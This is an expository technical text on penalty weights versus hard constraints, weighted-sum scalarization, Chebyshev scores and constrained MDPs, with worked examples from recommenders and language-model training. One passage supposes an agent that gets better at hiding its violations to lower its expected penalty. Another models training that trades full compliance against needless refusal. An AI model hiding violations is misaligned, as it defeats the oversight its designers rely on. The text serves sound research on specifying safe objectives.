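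A penalty need not aim to stop every offense. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that because enforcement also costs money, Becker concluded that there is an optimal amount of crime, at which society's total loss is smallest. In the running example, suppose the designer subtracts 1 from the recommender's objective for each unit by which quality falls short of 10. The recommender then goes to (7.07, 7.07, 0), where true utility is 14.14, compared with 13.66 under a hard floor of 5 on quality. The penalty does better because 1 is exactly what a unit of quality is worth in clicks. A designer who doesn't know that rate may prefer a floor, and may want a penalty so high that the recommender never incurs it.

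### Raising the weight

Suppose the recommender maximizes

x − w · max(0, 5 − y),

where x is clicks, y is quality and w is the penalty weight. It spends nothing on community well-being, so z is 0. When the budget is fully used, one more unit of quality costs about y/x clicks and saves w in penalties. The recommender therefore raises quality until y/x equals w, or until y reaches 5 and there is no more penalty to save.

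At w = 0.3 it settles at about (9.58, 2.87, 0). At w = 0.577, the shadow price of the hard floor, it reaches (8.66, 5, 0). Any larger weight gives the same result, so above 0.577 the penalty acts as a hard constraint. The next table compares this penalty with one equal to w times the square of the shortfall.

| Penalty weight | Quality, plain shortfall | Quality, squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|
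| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.27 |
| 0.3 | 2.87 | 4.22 |
| 0.577 | 5 | 4.56 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.73 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.97 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.997 |

The squared penalty never gets quality all the way to 5. Near the floor, a shortfall of 0.01 gains the recommender about 0.0058 clicks. With a weight of 1, the plain penalty subtracts 0.01 for that shortfall, more than the gain, but the squared penalty subtracts only 0.0001. Some small shortfall therefore always raises the recommender's score, and for a large weight w, the shortfall that maximizes the score is about 0.29/w.

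The difference comes from the shape of the penalty at the floor. The plain penalty has a kink there, since it is flat above 5 and has a slope of w immediately below. The squared penalty starts with a slope of zero, so a tiny violation adds almost no penalty. Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, identifies the plain penalty's nonzero slope as the reason a finite weight can enforce a rule exactly.

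Other smooth penalties have the same defect. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, argues that a penalty is at its minimum, 0, wherever the agent obeys the rule. If the penalty is also smooth, its slope there must be zero, so it can't offset a reward that is still rising as the agent starts to break the rule.

The squared penalty does have an advantage when the weight is too low. At w = 0.1 it keeps quality at 3.27, against 1.00 for the plain penalty, because it penalizes large shortfalls heavily. A designer who is unsure of the threshold might reasonably accept a small, permanent violation in exchange for this protection.

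### The exact penalty theorem

A penalty is *exact* if, above some finite weight, it gives the same optimum as the hard constraint. Abbasov and Dolgopolik both trace the idea to Eremin and Zangwill, and Abbasov lists Han and Mangasarian among those who developed it further. Zhou and Lange (2018), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, state the theorem for rules written as h(s) ≤ 0, with a penalty of λ · max(0, h(s)) for breaking each one. The penalized and constrained optima match when λ is larger than every rule's Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum.

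- **Local version.** If the functions are smooth and a condition on their curvature holds, a local optimum of the constrained problem is also a local optimum of the penalized problem.
- **Global version.** If the reward is concave, every h is convex and *Slater's condition* holds, the two problems have exactly the same optima. Slater's condition requires some outcome that satisfies every rule with room to spare.

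The penalty can also cover equality constraints, in which case it grows with the size of the deviation. The global version requires these constraints to be linear.

The global version follows from the shadow price:

1. Suppose the recommender lets quality fall short of the floor by an amount δ.
2. Because the problem is convex, the shadow price limits the gain to at most 0.577 · δ clicks.
3. The penalty costs w · δ.
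4. If w is above 0.577, every shortfall loses more than it gains.

The running example meets all the conditions, since (5, 6, 0) satisfies both the budget and the floor with room to spare.

Slater's condition rules out problems that have no finite multiplier. Suppose an agent maximizes x and the rule is x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies the rule, and no x satisfies it strictly. With a penalty of weight λ, the agent maximizes x − λx² and chooses x = 1/(2λ), which is above 0 for every finite λ.

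The weight should also be strictly above the multiplier. *Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (García-Castaño and Melguizo-Padial, 2026) gives an example in which an agent maximizes x between −1 and 1, subject to x ≤ 0. At a weight of 1, which equals the multiplier, the best penalized score equals the best score under the constraint, so the penalty is exact by the paper's definition. But every x from 0 to 1 achieves that score, so the agent may still violate the constraint.

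### Rewards with more than one peak

Few of the objectives that AI systems optimize are concave, and without concavity the multiplier can be a misleading guide to the weight needed. García-Castaño and Melguizo-Padial prove a more general criterion. A weight λ is exact if and only if, for every δ, freeing the agent to break the rule by up to δ would let it earn at most λ · δ more reward. The smallest exact weight is therefore the largest gain per unit of violation. In a convex problem, that ratio is highest for the smallest violations, where it equals the shadow price, but in other problems it may be highest for a large violation.

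For example, the reward with two peaks from the discussion of bans is the larger of −(s − 10)² and −1 − (s − 3)². Suppose a rule requires s to be at most 5. The best permitted option is s = 3, with a reward of −1. It is well inside the boundary, so the rule's multiplier is 0. A weight of 0.1 exceeds this multiplier but is too small to enforce the rule, because s = 9.95 scores −0.50 after the penalty and the optimizer breaks the rule by almost 5 units. The penalty is exact only from a weight of about 0.202.

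That number assumes an optimizer that finds the highest point. An optimizer that climbs in small steps from s = 10 stays on the wrong peak until the weight exceeds about 7.1. With a weight of 0.5, it stops at 9.75. Dolgopolik considers such local optima outside the permitted set a very important practical problem. An optimizer that starts at s = 3 satisfies the rule even without a penalty. A designer who tested only this weak optimizer might conclude that a weight of 0.1 was enough, but at that weight a stronger optimizer would find the other peak.

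A finite weight can be enough even without convexity. In another example from García-Castaño and Melguizo-Padial, neither the objective nor the permitted set is convex, and the smallest exact weight is 4. A result associated with the mathematician Frank Clarke gives a sufficient weight without finding the optimum. Suppose the reward never changes by more than L per unit of distance, which makes it *Lipschitz* with constant L, and the penalty is λ times the distance to the nearest permitted outcome. Moving back to that outcome lowers the reward by at most L per unit of distance and lowers the penalty by λ per unit, so any weight above L is enough.

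García-Castaño and Melguizo-Padial prove a version for other measures of violation. If the distance to the nearest permitted outcome is at most κ times the measured violation, a weight of L · κ suffices. For the click-maximizing recommender, L is 1 and κ is about 1.155, so the guaranteed weight is twice what it needs. The result doesn't require convexity, but the designer must know how fast the reward can change.

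No finite weight works if the reward jumps at the boundary, as when a firm earns a fixed bonus for crossing a line by any amount. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, a small enough violation is penalized less than the bonus is worth. Whether a finite weight works also depends on how violation is measured. Abbasov's condition requires that, from any point just outside the permitted set, there is a direction in which the measured violation falls at some minimum rate. If that holds and the reward is Lipschitz near a permitted local optimum, a finite weight keeps the agent there. Abbasov proves that two standard textbook conditions imply this one, and his condition also covers measures with corners. Squared shortfalls fail it because their slope shrinks to zero near the boundary.

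### When a calibrated weight stops working

A designer usually sets a weight by testing it, so the weight suits the opportunities the agent had during the test. The next table shows what happens to the recommender when those opportunities change.

| Change | Smallest weight that keeps quality at 5 | Quality at a weight of 0.6 | Quality at a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | 5 | 5 |
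| Budget rises from 100 to 400 | 0.258 | 5 | 5 |
| Designer adds a floor of 5 under well-being, with the same weight | 0.707 | 4.57 | 5 |
| Budget falls from 100 to 40 | 1.29 | 3.25 | 4.47 |
| Reward per click rises tenfold | 5.77 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The tenfold rise does the most damage. A weight of 1 had a comfortable margin before the rise, but now it leaves quality near 1, and true utility falls from 13.66 to 10.95. This could happen with no change to the penalty, for example if advertisers started to pay more per click. A hard floor would have kept quality at 5 throughout.

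More resources don't necessarily weaken a penalty. With a budget of 400, gaining quality means giving up fewer clicks, so a smaller weight is enough. But a second patch can weaken the first because both draw on the same budget. The designer could guard against changes in the reward by tying the weight to it, such as by setting it to 0.6 times the current price of a click. That would handle the last row of the table but not the two above it.

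Whether a finite penalty acts as a hard constraint also depends on how well the agent controls the outcome. Suppose the quality of the recommended videos can be up to 0.5 higher or lower than the recommender plans, with every value equally likely. At a weight of 1, the recommender plans for a quality of 4.93 and falls short of 5 in 57 percent of cases. At a weight of 10, it plans for 5.44 and falls short in 6 percent, and at 100 it still falls short in 0.7 percent. The uncertainty smooths out the kink in the expected penalty, so the recommender adds quality only until the weight times the probability of a shortfall equals the clicks lost per extra unit of quality. A higher weight therefore makes violations rarer without eliminating them.

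### One weight for every problem

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing rules on AI agents that use tools, argues that finite penalties can't in general replace hard constraints. The argument uses a small example. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. The risky action breaks a rule with probability ε, which costs a penalty M, and otherwise earns G. Its average reward is (1 − ε)G − εM, so the agent takes the risk if

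ε < G / (G + M).

With G = 1 and M = 99, the agent accepts any risk below 1 percent. Raising M to 999,999 lowers the limit to one in a million. For any finite M, the agent still accepts a small enough risk.

This is consistent with the exact penalty theorem, which only guarantees that a sufficient weight can be found once the problem is given. Besanson shows that any weight chosen in advance fails on some problem. If ε is known to be 1 percent, a penalty above 99 deters the agent, but no single penalty works for every ε.

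In Proposition 1, Besanson makes the stronger claim that in some settings no finite penalty works. The example doesn't quite prove this, because in any one setting ε is fixed and a large enough M works. A setting in which the agent can always find another action with the same gain and an even smaller risk would prove it. The gain per unit of risk would then have no upper limit, a case that García-Castaño and Melguizo-Padial's criterion excludes.

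Whether the agent's choice is a mistake depends on what M stands for. If M is the true harm of a violation, an agent that accepts a one-in-a-million risk for a worthwhile gain is behaving sensibly. The example is an objection to penalties only if the designer intends the prohibition to be absolute. The case is more worrying if ε is the probability of detection, as in Becker's model. An agent that gets better at hiding its violations then faces a smaller expected penalty, though each violation does the same harm.

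Besanson contrasts the penalty with a constrained Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem that keeps costs separate from the reward and sets a limit on them. If each violation has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0, the risky action is forbidden no matter how large G is.

### The costs of a very large weight

A designer who doesn't know the threshold could choose an enormous weight. This would be harmless in an exact calculation, since any weight above the threshold gives the same optimum. But real optimizers work with limited precision, noisy data and uncertain outcomes, so an enormous weight may cause problems in practice.

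Abbasov notes that a squared penalty becomes increasingly ill-conditioned as its weight rises, meaning that the score curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose an optimizer climbs in steps proportional to the slope. Raising the weight from 1 to 1,000 raises the penalty's curvature from 2 to 2,000, so the optimizer must shrink its steps in proportion to avoid overshooting. If the reward has a curvature of 0.1 in another direction, reducing the error in that direction to a tenth of its size takes about 45 steps at the lower weight and 46,000 at the higher one.

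Large penalty weights also make it harder to learn from samples. *CSPO* (2026), on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, warns that they amplify the random variation in the training signal and can make the agent overly conservative. Suppose a violation happens once in 1,000 attempts and carries a penalty of 10,000. The average penalty is 10 per attempt, but an agent learning from batches of 100 attempts will see no violation in about 90 percent of them. In the rest, the average penalty is at least 100, or ten times the true average.

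Noisy measurements also bias the penalty. If the true shortfall is 0 but the estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the average penalized shortfall is 0.5, because the penalty counts negative estimates as 0. A large weight then heavily penalizes behavior that obeys the rule. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes a related bias that arises when a learner estimates both the size of a violation and its slope from samples. Earlier methods dealt with it by collecting more data or averaging over many updates.

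Even without noisy learning, a large weight can stop an agent from doing its task. Suppose a delivery is worth 100 to a robot, every route has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, and the designer sets the penalty for an injury at a billion. The expected penalty is 1,000 per trip, so the robot never leaves the depot. A constraint that allows no risk at all would have the same effect. If staying in the depot also carries some risk, the robot picks the safest option, even when the difference in risk is tiny, and the value of its deliveries hardly affects the decision.

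### Constraints and penalties in language-model training

Developers of language models often use penalties, some of which have kinks. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted fine-tuning (further training on examples) to preserve some of a model's earlier preferences between words. Their penalty grows in proportion to how far a preference falls below its original strength and is 0 if it doesn't fall below it, like the penalty for the floor under quality. They note that a finite weight still permits some violations. A kink makes an exact penalty possible, but only if the weight is high enough.

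Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, prove that a constraint and a penalty can be equivalent when a model is trained on prompts that people could reasonably answer from several perspectives. Ordinary training on human preferences can turn a slight advantage for one perspective into near-total dominance. To prevent this, the developer specifies a target mix of perspectives, and the constraint keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's mix and the target within a tolerance ε. For each prompt, if ε is above 0 and the constraint binds, there is a finite penalty weight that gives the same unique optimum as the constraint. This weight can depend on the prompt, on ε and on how strongly training pursues reward.

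Their formula for the optimal mix makes it possible to work out an example. Suppose a prompt has two perspectives, answers from the same perspective earn the same reward, the model was evenly split before training, and the target is also an even split. Without the new penalty, training gives one perspective 99 percent of the answers. With the usual penalty on drift set at 1 point per unit, a weight w on the new penalty changes the odds in favor of the dominant perspective from 99 to

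99^(1/(1 + w)).

A weight of 1 leaves it with 91 percent of the answers, a weight of 9 with 61 percent, and a weight of 99 with 51 percent. The weight of 9 gives the same result as a constraint with a tolerance of about 0.026. No finite weight gives exactly half, because the divergence, like a squared shortfall, has zero slope where the two mixes agree.

The weight needed also depends on the size of the reward. If the rewards in this example were ten times as large, a weight of 9 would again leave the dominant perspective with 99 percent of the answers. Dierking and colleagues' training objective uses one weight for all prompts, while their proof covers one prompt at a time. With a shared weight, the model will stray furthest from the target on prompts where one perspective earns much more reward than the others. Their training method also pools the mix across prompts instead of measuring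 it for each one. In preliminary tests in two settings, the method brought the overall mix on one value closer to the target while training still pushed the model towards the rewarded side of another value.

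## Which trade-offs a weighted sum of reward and penalty can reach

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty weight will often try several and keep the one whose result looks best. That works only if some weight produces the compromise the designer wants, and for some sets of options no weight does.

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, and the designer scores each from 0 to 10 on reward and on safety. With reward listed first, policy A scores (10, 0), B scores (0, 10) and C scores (4, 4). The designer subtracts w points for every point of safety below 10, so the agent maximizes

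reward − w · (10 − safety).

Since 10w is the same for every policy, this ranks them the same way as reward + w · safety, which is a *weighted sum*, or linear scalarization. A scores 10, B scores 10w and C scores 4 + 4w. C beats A only if w is above 1.5 and beats B only if w is below 0.67, so no weight selects C. The agent follows A at any weight below 1 and B at any weight above 1. At a weight of 1, A and B tie at 10 and C scores 8.

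A designer who tries weights of 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2 will get policies A, A, B and B. Trying more weights in between won't produce C, so the designer may wrongly conclude that the agent has no moderate policy. Yet C is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no available option improves one of its scores without lowering the other.

### Supported and unsupported points

On a graph with reward on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight w. Moving the line outwards without changing its slope increases the sum, so the best policy is the last one the line touches. If policy C lies below the line segment joining policies A and B, any such line through C has A or B beyond it, so no choice of w makes C the best policy.

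A Pareto-optimal point is *supported* if some line can touch it last, and *unsupported* otherwise. C is unsupported because it lies inside the line from A to B. If C scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie outside that line, and the agent would choose it at any weight between 0.67 and 1.5.

The general theorem has two halves:

- Any option that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal. If another option were at least as good on every attribute and better on one, its sum would be higher.
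- If the attainable scores form a convex set, every Pareto-optimal option maximizes some weighted sum, though some of the weights may be 0. To see why, take a Pareto-optimal option and consider all the scores that would beat it on every attribute. These scores form a convex set that doesn't overlap the attainable one. Two convex sets that don't overlap always have a straight line between them (or a plane, with three attributes), and the tilt of that line gives the weights.

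Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for why minimizing a weighted sum reaches all parts of the Pareto set only when the Pareto curve is convex, which they called already well known. (Their convex curve corresponds to one that bulges outwards when the agent maximizes.) Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, made the same case for reinforcement learning and supplied three test problems with known Pareto-optimal policies.

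The three-attribute recommender doesn't have this problem, because its feasible set is convex. With weights a, b and c on clicks, quality and well-being, it ends at 10 · (a, b, c) / √(a² + b² + c²). For example, a designer can reach (8, 6, 0) with weights of 4, 3 and 0.

Unsupported options arise easily when there are few options to choose from. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. No pair of prices per kilo would make that site the most profitable, so a weighted sum of the two minerals can't produce this preference.

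### Tossing a coin between the extremes

If the agent may choose between A and B by tossing a coin, it averages (5, 5), which beats C on both counts. Varying the odds produces every average on the line from A to B, and C lies below that line. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on the fact that once an agent may use randomized policies, the attainable averages form a convex set, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weights.

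A weighted sum still gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin toss. At a weight of 1, A, B and the coin toss all score 10, so a learner could settle on A and stay there. At any other weight, the better of A and B scores higher than the coin toss. As Roijers and colleagues note, a sequential problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize.

No single run gets the average scores, either. Half the runs have no safety and the other half have no reward, whereas C scores 4 on both every time. Roijers and colleagues mention treating a patient as a case where a randomized policy may be undesirable or even unethical. If the agent chooses many times within one run, it can alternate between A and B and come close to (5, 5) in every run. That is reasonable when safety adds up over time, as with a factory's yearly emissions, but not when one unsafe day can kill somebody.

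### Scores that are not sums

The *Chebyshev score* is the usual alternative to a weighted sum. The designer picks an ideal point, here (10, 10), and the agent minimizes its largest weighted shortfall from that point. With weights of 0.5 on both attributes, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and B and 3 for C, so C wins. If the two weights add to 1, C wins whenever the weight on reward is between 0.375 and 0.625. The usual refinement adds a tiny multiple of the sum of the shortfalls to the score, which breaks ties between options such as (4, 4) and (4, 6). Roijers and colleagues cite a proof that the refined score can reach the whole Pareto front, whatever its shape.

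The drawback is that scores no longer add up over time, and most reinforcement learning methods assume that they do. In an example from the same survey, the ideal point is (3, 3) and an agent collects (0, 3) in one step and (3, 0) in the next. The total equals the ideal point, so its score is 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the results gives −3.03. To score the total correctly, the agent has to keep track of what it has already collected, which can make the problem too large to solve.

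*gTLO* (2022), which presents a method for learning policies in the dents of a Pareto front, points out that scoring the average outcome generally gives a different result from scoring each run and averaging the scores. The coin toss has an average outcome of (5, 5), whose largest weighted shortfall is 2.5, better than C's 3. But each run of the coin toss has a shortfall of 5. A designer who wants every run to be acceptable should therefore score each run before averaging.

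Strict priority, or *lexicographic* ordering, compares policies on safety first and uses reward only to break ties. It selects B, or A if reward comes first, so it also misses C. It selects C if safety counts only up to a threshold of 4, because B and C then tie on safety and C has more reward. The plain shortfall penalty from the discussion of exact penalties can also select C. If the agent loses w points for each point of safety below 4, A scores 10 − 4w, B scores 0 and C scores 4, so C scores highest at any weight above 1.5. Unlike the weighted sum, this penalty can select C because safety above 4 doesn't raise the score.

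However, the designer has to set the threshold correctly. With a threshold of 5, the agent chooses C only when the weight is between 1.5 and 4. Above 4 it switches to B, which earns nothing. So if the threshold is one point too high and the designer picks a large weight out of caution, the agent again fails to choose the compromise.

A learner may fail to find a point that is reachable in theory. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared several learners on small problems. Weighted-sum learners struggled in the dents of the front, as expected, but both they and the Chebyshev learners also lost some solutions they had found during training. Pareto Q-learning, which looks for a whole set of Pareto-optimal policies, found most of them. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed Chebyshev score handles dents better than a weighted sum but still has trouble when the front also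 has gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses nonlinear scores that could in principle reach the dents, including one that puts the most pressure on whichever objective is doing worst, and describes how they fail in practice.

Random outcomes add a further difficulty. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) attribute part of it to learners that choose each action locally and part to noisy estimates of each action's value.

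### Objectives that no single reward expresses

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations restrict which solutions an agent can find and that a single number cannot represent some preferences, including lexicographic ones. They are responding to researchers who hold that a designer can express any goal as the maximization of one stream of reward.

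Skalse and Abate (2024) turned this objection into a theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action. They consider a rule that ranks all policies by their average totals on several such rewards. Their Theorem 1 states that if any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. So if no weighted sum reproduces the ranking, no single Markovian reward does either. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

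Skalse and Abate then show that four natural rules fail, apart from degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy already meets:

- strict priority among the rewards
- maximizing the worst of the rewards
- counting how many rewards reach their thresholds
- maximizing one reward while another stays above a threshold

The three policies show that no single reward can reproduce the second rule's ranking. A and B both have a worst score of 0, so the rule ranks them equal, and a single reward would have to give them the same value, r. A coin toss between them would then also have an average value of r. But the coin toss has a worst average score of 5, so the rule ranks it above A, whereas the single reward would rank them equal.

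Strict priority fails for a different reason, which is that its ranking can flip when the odds change slightly. Following B 40 percent of the time and A otherwise averages (6, 4), which beats C on the tie-break if safety comes first. Following B 39.9 percent of the time averages (6.01, 3.99) and loses to C. No single reward can reproduce this jump, because its average changes gradually with the odds. Without randomization, a weight of 2 on safety is enough, since it gives B 20 points, C 12 and A 10, the same order as strict priority.

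The theorem matters less if the designer only needs C to be the best policy, because a reward of 1 for C and 0 for the others is enough. Skalse and Abate note that every fixed, non-random policy is optimal under some reward. But a designer who could write the reward for C would already know that C was best. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly because learners in complicated environments seldom find the best one, so the order of the imperfect policies matters too. This is a good reason to care about the policies a learner might plausibly reach, though perhaps not about every policy. Skalse and Abate leave open how much is lost by approximating such a rule with a single reward.

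Skalse and Abate's result doesn't rule out learning these objectives. Specialized algorithms exist for several of them, and when the rule is a smooth function of the average totals, Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner could optimize it directly by gradient ascent.

### Every attribute, at the wrong rate

Even if a designer finds every omitted attribute and adds a penalty for its loss, the resulting proxy may still trade attributes off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues study this case in their work on nearly correct proxies. In their model, human value is a continuous, strictly increasing function of a list of attributes. The agent maximizes a different continuous, strictly increasing function of the same attributes, which they call a *tradeoff proxy* and which need not be a weighted sum.

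An agent that maximizes such a proxy aims for the Pareto frontier, because any outcome that improved one attribute without worsening the others would have a higher proxy score. For example, an agent that counts only reward has no reason to prefer a (reward, safety) outcome of (10, 3) to one of (10, 0), but any positive weight on safety makes it choose (10, 3). Including an attribute in the proxy therefore prevents harm to it that brings no gain in the others.

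This guarantee doesn't rule out frontier points that are bad for people. When the feasible set is bounded, Cross and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.1 that some tradeoff proxy brings human value down to a given level or below as optimization grows stronger, if and only if the Pareto frontier contains a point at or below that level. One direction follows from the guarantee, since an optimizer that ends on the frontier can't do worse than the worst point there. For the other direction, they construct a proxy whose curve of equal scores touches the feasible set only at that worst point.

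In the three-attribute recommender, one of the worst points on the frontier is (10, 0, 0), with a true utility of 10. The following proxy leads there:

x + (y² + z²) / 40.

This proxy rises with quality and well-being, but the first units of each add almost nothing to the score. When the budget is fully used, y² + z² equals 100 − x², so the score is x + (100 − x²)/40, which rises until x reaches its maximum of 10. A recommender with this proxy therefore ends at the same point as one that counts only clicks.

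A plain weighted sum tolerates error better here. The next table shows what happens when the designer overweights clicks. The true weights are equal, and the starting point has a true utility of 15.

| Weights on clicks, quality, well-being | Outcome | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77) | 17.32 |
| 1.2, 1, 1 | (6.47, 5.39, 5.39) | 17.25 |
| 2, 1, 1 | (8.16, 4.08, 4.08) | 16.33 |
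| 4, 1, 1 | (9.43, 2.36, 2.36) | 14.14 |
| 10, 1, 1 | (9.90, 0.99, 0.99) | 11.88 |

A 20 percent error in the recommender's weight on clicks does almost no harm, and people stay better off than at the start until that weight is about three times too high. The recommender's frontier is smoothly curved, so a small change in the weights moves the outcome only slightly. But with policies A, B and C, changing the weight from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the outcome from one extreme to the other. A designer who knows the weights only roughly faces more risk when the frontier has few options or flat stretches.

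Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that runs a restaurant and buys ingredients on a budget. Its objective depends on the number of meals served and on customers' satisfaction, both of which it can measure accurately. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every point on the curved edge of the feasible region is Pareto-optimal, including the one where the restaurant serves the most meals and satisfaction is lowest. Some proxy that rises with both attributes has its maximum there, though the owners may have expected a compromise just because they trained the agent to increase both.

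By Corollary 6.1, a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome for some choice of human values if and only if the feasible set, including its boundary, contains a point that neither dominates nor is dominated by any other point. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. All three policies meet this condition. If people value 2 · reward + safety, then A is worth 20 to them, C 12 and B 10. An agent that maximizes reward + 2 · safety picks B, their worst option, although its objective uses the same two attributes.

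The recommender doesn't meet the condition, because (0, 0, 0) is feasible and every other outcome is better. More generally, full catastrophe of this kind is impossible wherever all quantities can be at their minimums at once, unless that is the only option. Cross and colleagues call the required shape possible but not terribly natural, and they say the same of the shapes that rule out even partial catastrophe. The usual case therefore lies in between, with a loss that depends on how bad the worst corner of the frontier is.

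### Choosing the weights

We can avoid guessing the rates by postponing the choice of policy. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport planner who balances commuters' time against pollution when the price of pollution changes daily. The planner can compute a policy for each plausible price in advance and pick one later. Roijers and colleagues extend the idea to values that have no price, such as a view that a new train line would spoil. People find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, so the planner should show them the alternatives. But if the planner finds these alternatives using weighted sums, they include only supported options, and people who would have liked C never see it.

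Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train on a fixed weighted sum of several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Let A be full compliance with a risky request, B a refusal, and C a careful partial answer, with the same scores as before. Suppose that all three are equally common before training, and that the objective subtracts 1 point for each unit of drift from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each kind of answer by e raised to its score and rescales the results to sum to 1.

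| Weight on harmlessness | Full compliance (A) | Refusal (B) | Partial answer (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 1.1 | 26% | 69% | 5% |

With the penalty on drift, raising the weight on harmlessness still mostly replaces full compliance with refusal, but the change is gradual, though still steep. Careful partial answers fall from a third of all answers to at most 6.5 percent, whatever the weight. If they scored (6, 6), they would make up 79 percent of answers at a weight of 1. Before adjusting the weight further, a developer could therefore check how the reward models score the answers people want. If those scores are too low, improving the reward models would help more than adjusting the weight.

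These scores are invented, and real objectives may conflict much less. *Harmony Harness* (2026) improves harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act as an agent, without training the model itself. It uses Chebyshev scores with several sets of weights at once, because a single weighted sum can miss whole regions of the front. It notes that this advantage matters only when the objectives conflict, and in its tests they hardly did. On one benchmark, SecRepoBench, the search kept two harnesses in the early generations, neither better than the other on both objectives. By the last generation, a single harness was best on both. The Chebyshev score still helped guide the search by rejecting changes that improved one objective but worsened the other.

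## Constraints on averages, probabilities and worst cases

A designer who can't find a penalty weight that produces the right compromise can instead set a limit on a quantity such as pollution or accidents and have the agent maximize its reward within that limit. For an agent that acts repeatedly, the standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book.

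A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. Each action has a reward r and a cost c. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a government that must limit the spread of a virus without shutting down the economy. Because the limit applies to an average, it doesn't forbid any particular action.

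### Choosing frequencies instead of actions

An action affects which states the agent visits later, so reward and cost depend on the policy in a complicated way. The solution in Altman's book is to choose visit frequencies directly. Let f(s, a) be the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The problem becomes

maximize the sum of f(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to the sum of f(s, a) · c(s, a) being at most d.

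The shares f(s, a) can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear in f, so the problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The best policy takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total share of time in s.

A minimal example has one state and two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, the safe action gives a reward of 4 at no cost, and the average cost may be at most 0.2. If the agent takes the risky action a fraction f of the time, its average reward is 4 + 6f and its average cost is f, so f can't exceed 0.2. The best it can do is take the risky action 20 percent of the time, for an average reward of 5.2. An agent that must always take the same action has to take the safe one, for a reward of 4.

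Optimal policies for these problems may need to randomize, but according to Szepesvári, a CMDP with n constraints always has an optimal policy that does so in at most n states. He also gives reasons to avoid randomizing. For example, if a website chooses at random what each customer sees, it is hard to explain or account for any particular decision. But forbidding randomization makes the problem much harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof turns a map of N cities into a CMDP that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves its home city. If later rewards count for less, the agent's total equals one particular value only if it returns home every N steps, and it must then have visited every city exactly once. Finding such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

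The best policy can also depend on how often the agent starts in each state. In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent that starts in the left state can stay there and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 of the main reward but loses 1 of a second reward. An agent that starts in the right state earns 1 of each. Only the first step counts, and the average of the second reward must not fall below 0. If 80 percent of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in 25 percent of those runs. If only 60 percent start there, it moves right in about 67 percent of them. The second reward earned in runs that start on the right offsets the losses in runs that start on the left.

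### Why no weight selects the mixture

Suppose the designer of the two-action agent subtracts a penalty of w from the reward for each unit of cost. The risky action is then worth 10 − w and the safe one 4. The agent always takes the risky action when w is below 6 and never takes it when w is above 6. When w is 6, every policy has an average value of 4. As with the coin toss between policies A and B, no weight makes the mixture the only optimal policy.

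An exact penalty can still select the mixture if it applies to the average. Subtracting w · max(0, average cost − 0.2) works for any w above 6. But this isn't a reward for individual actions, because the penalty for one risky action depends on how often the agent takes risky actions.

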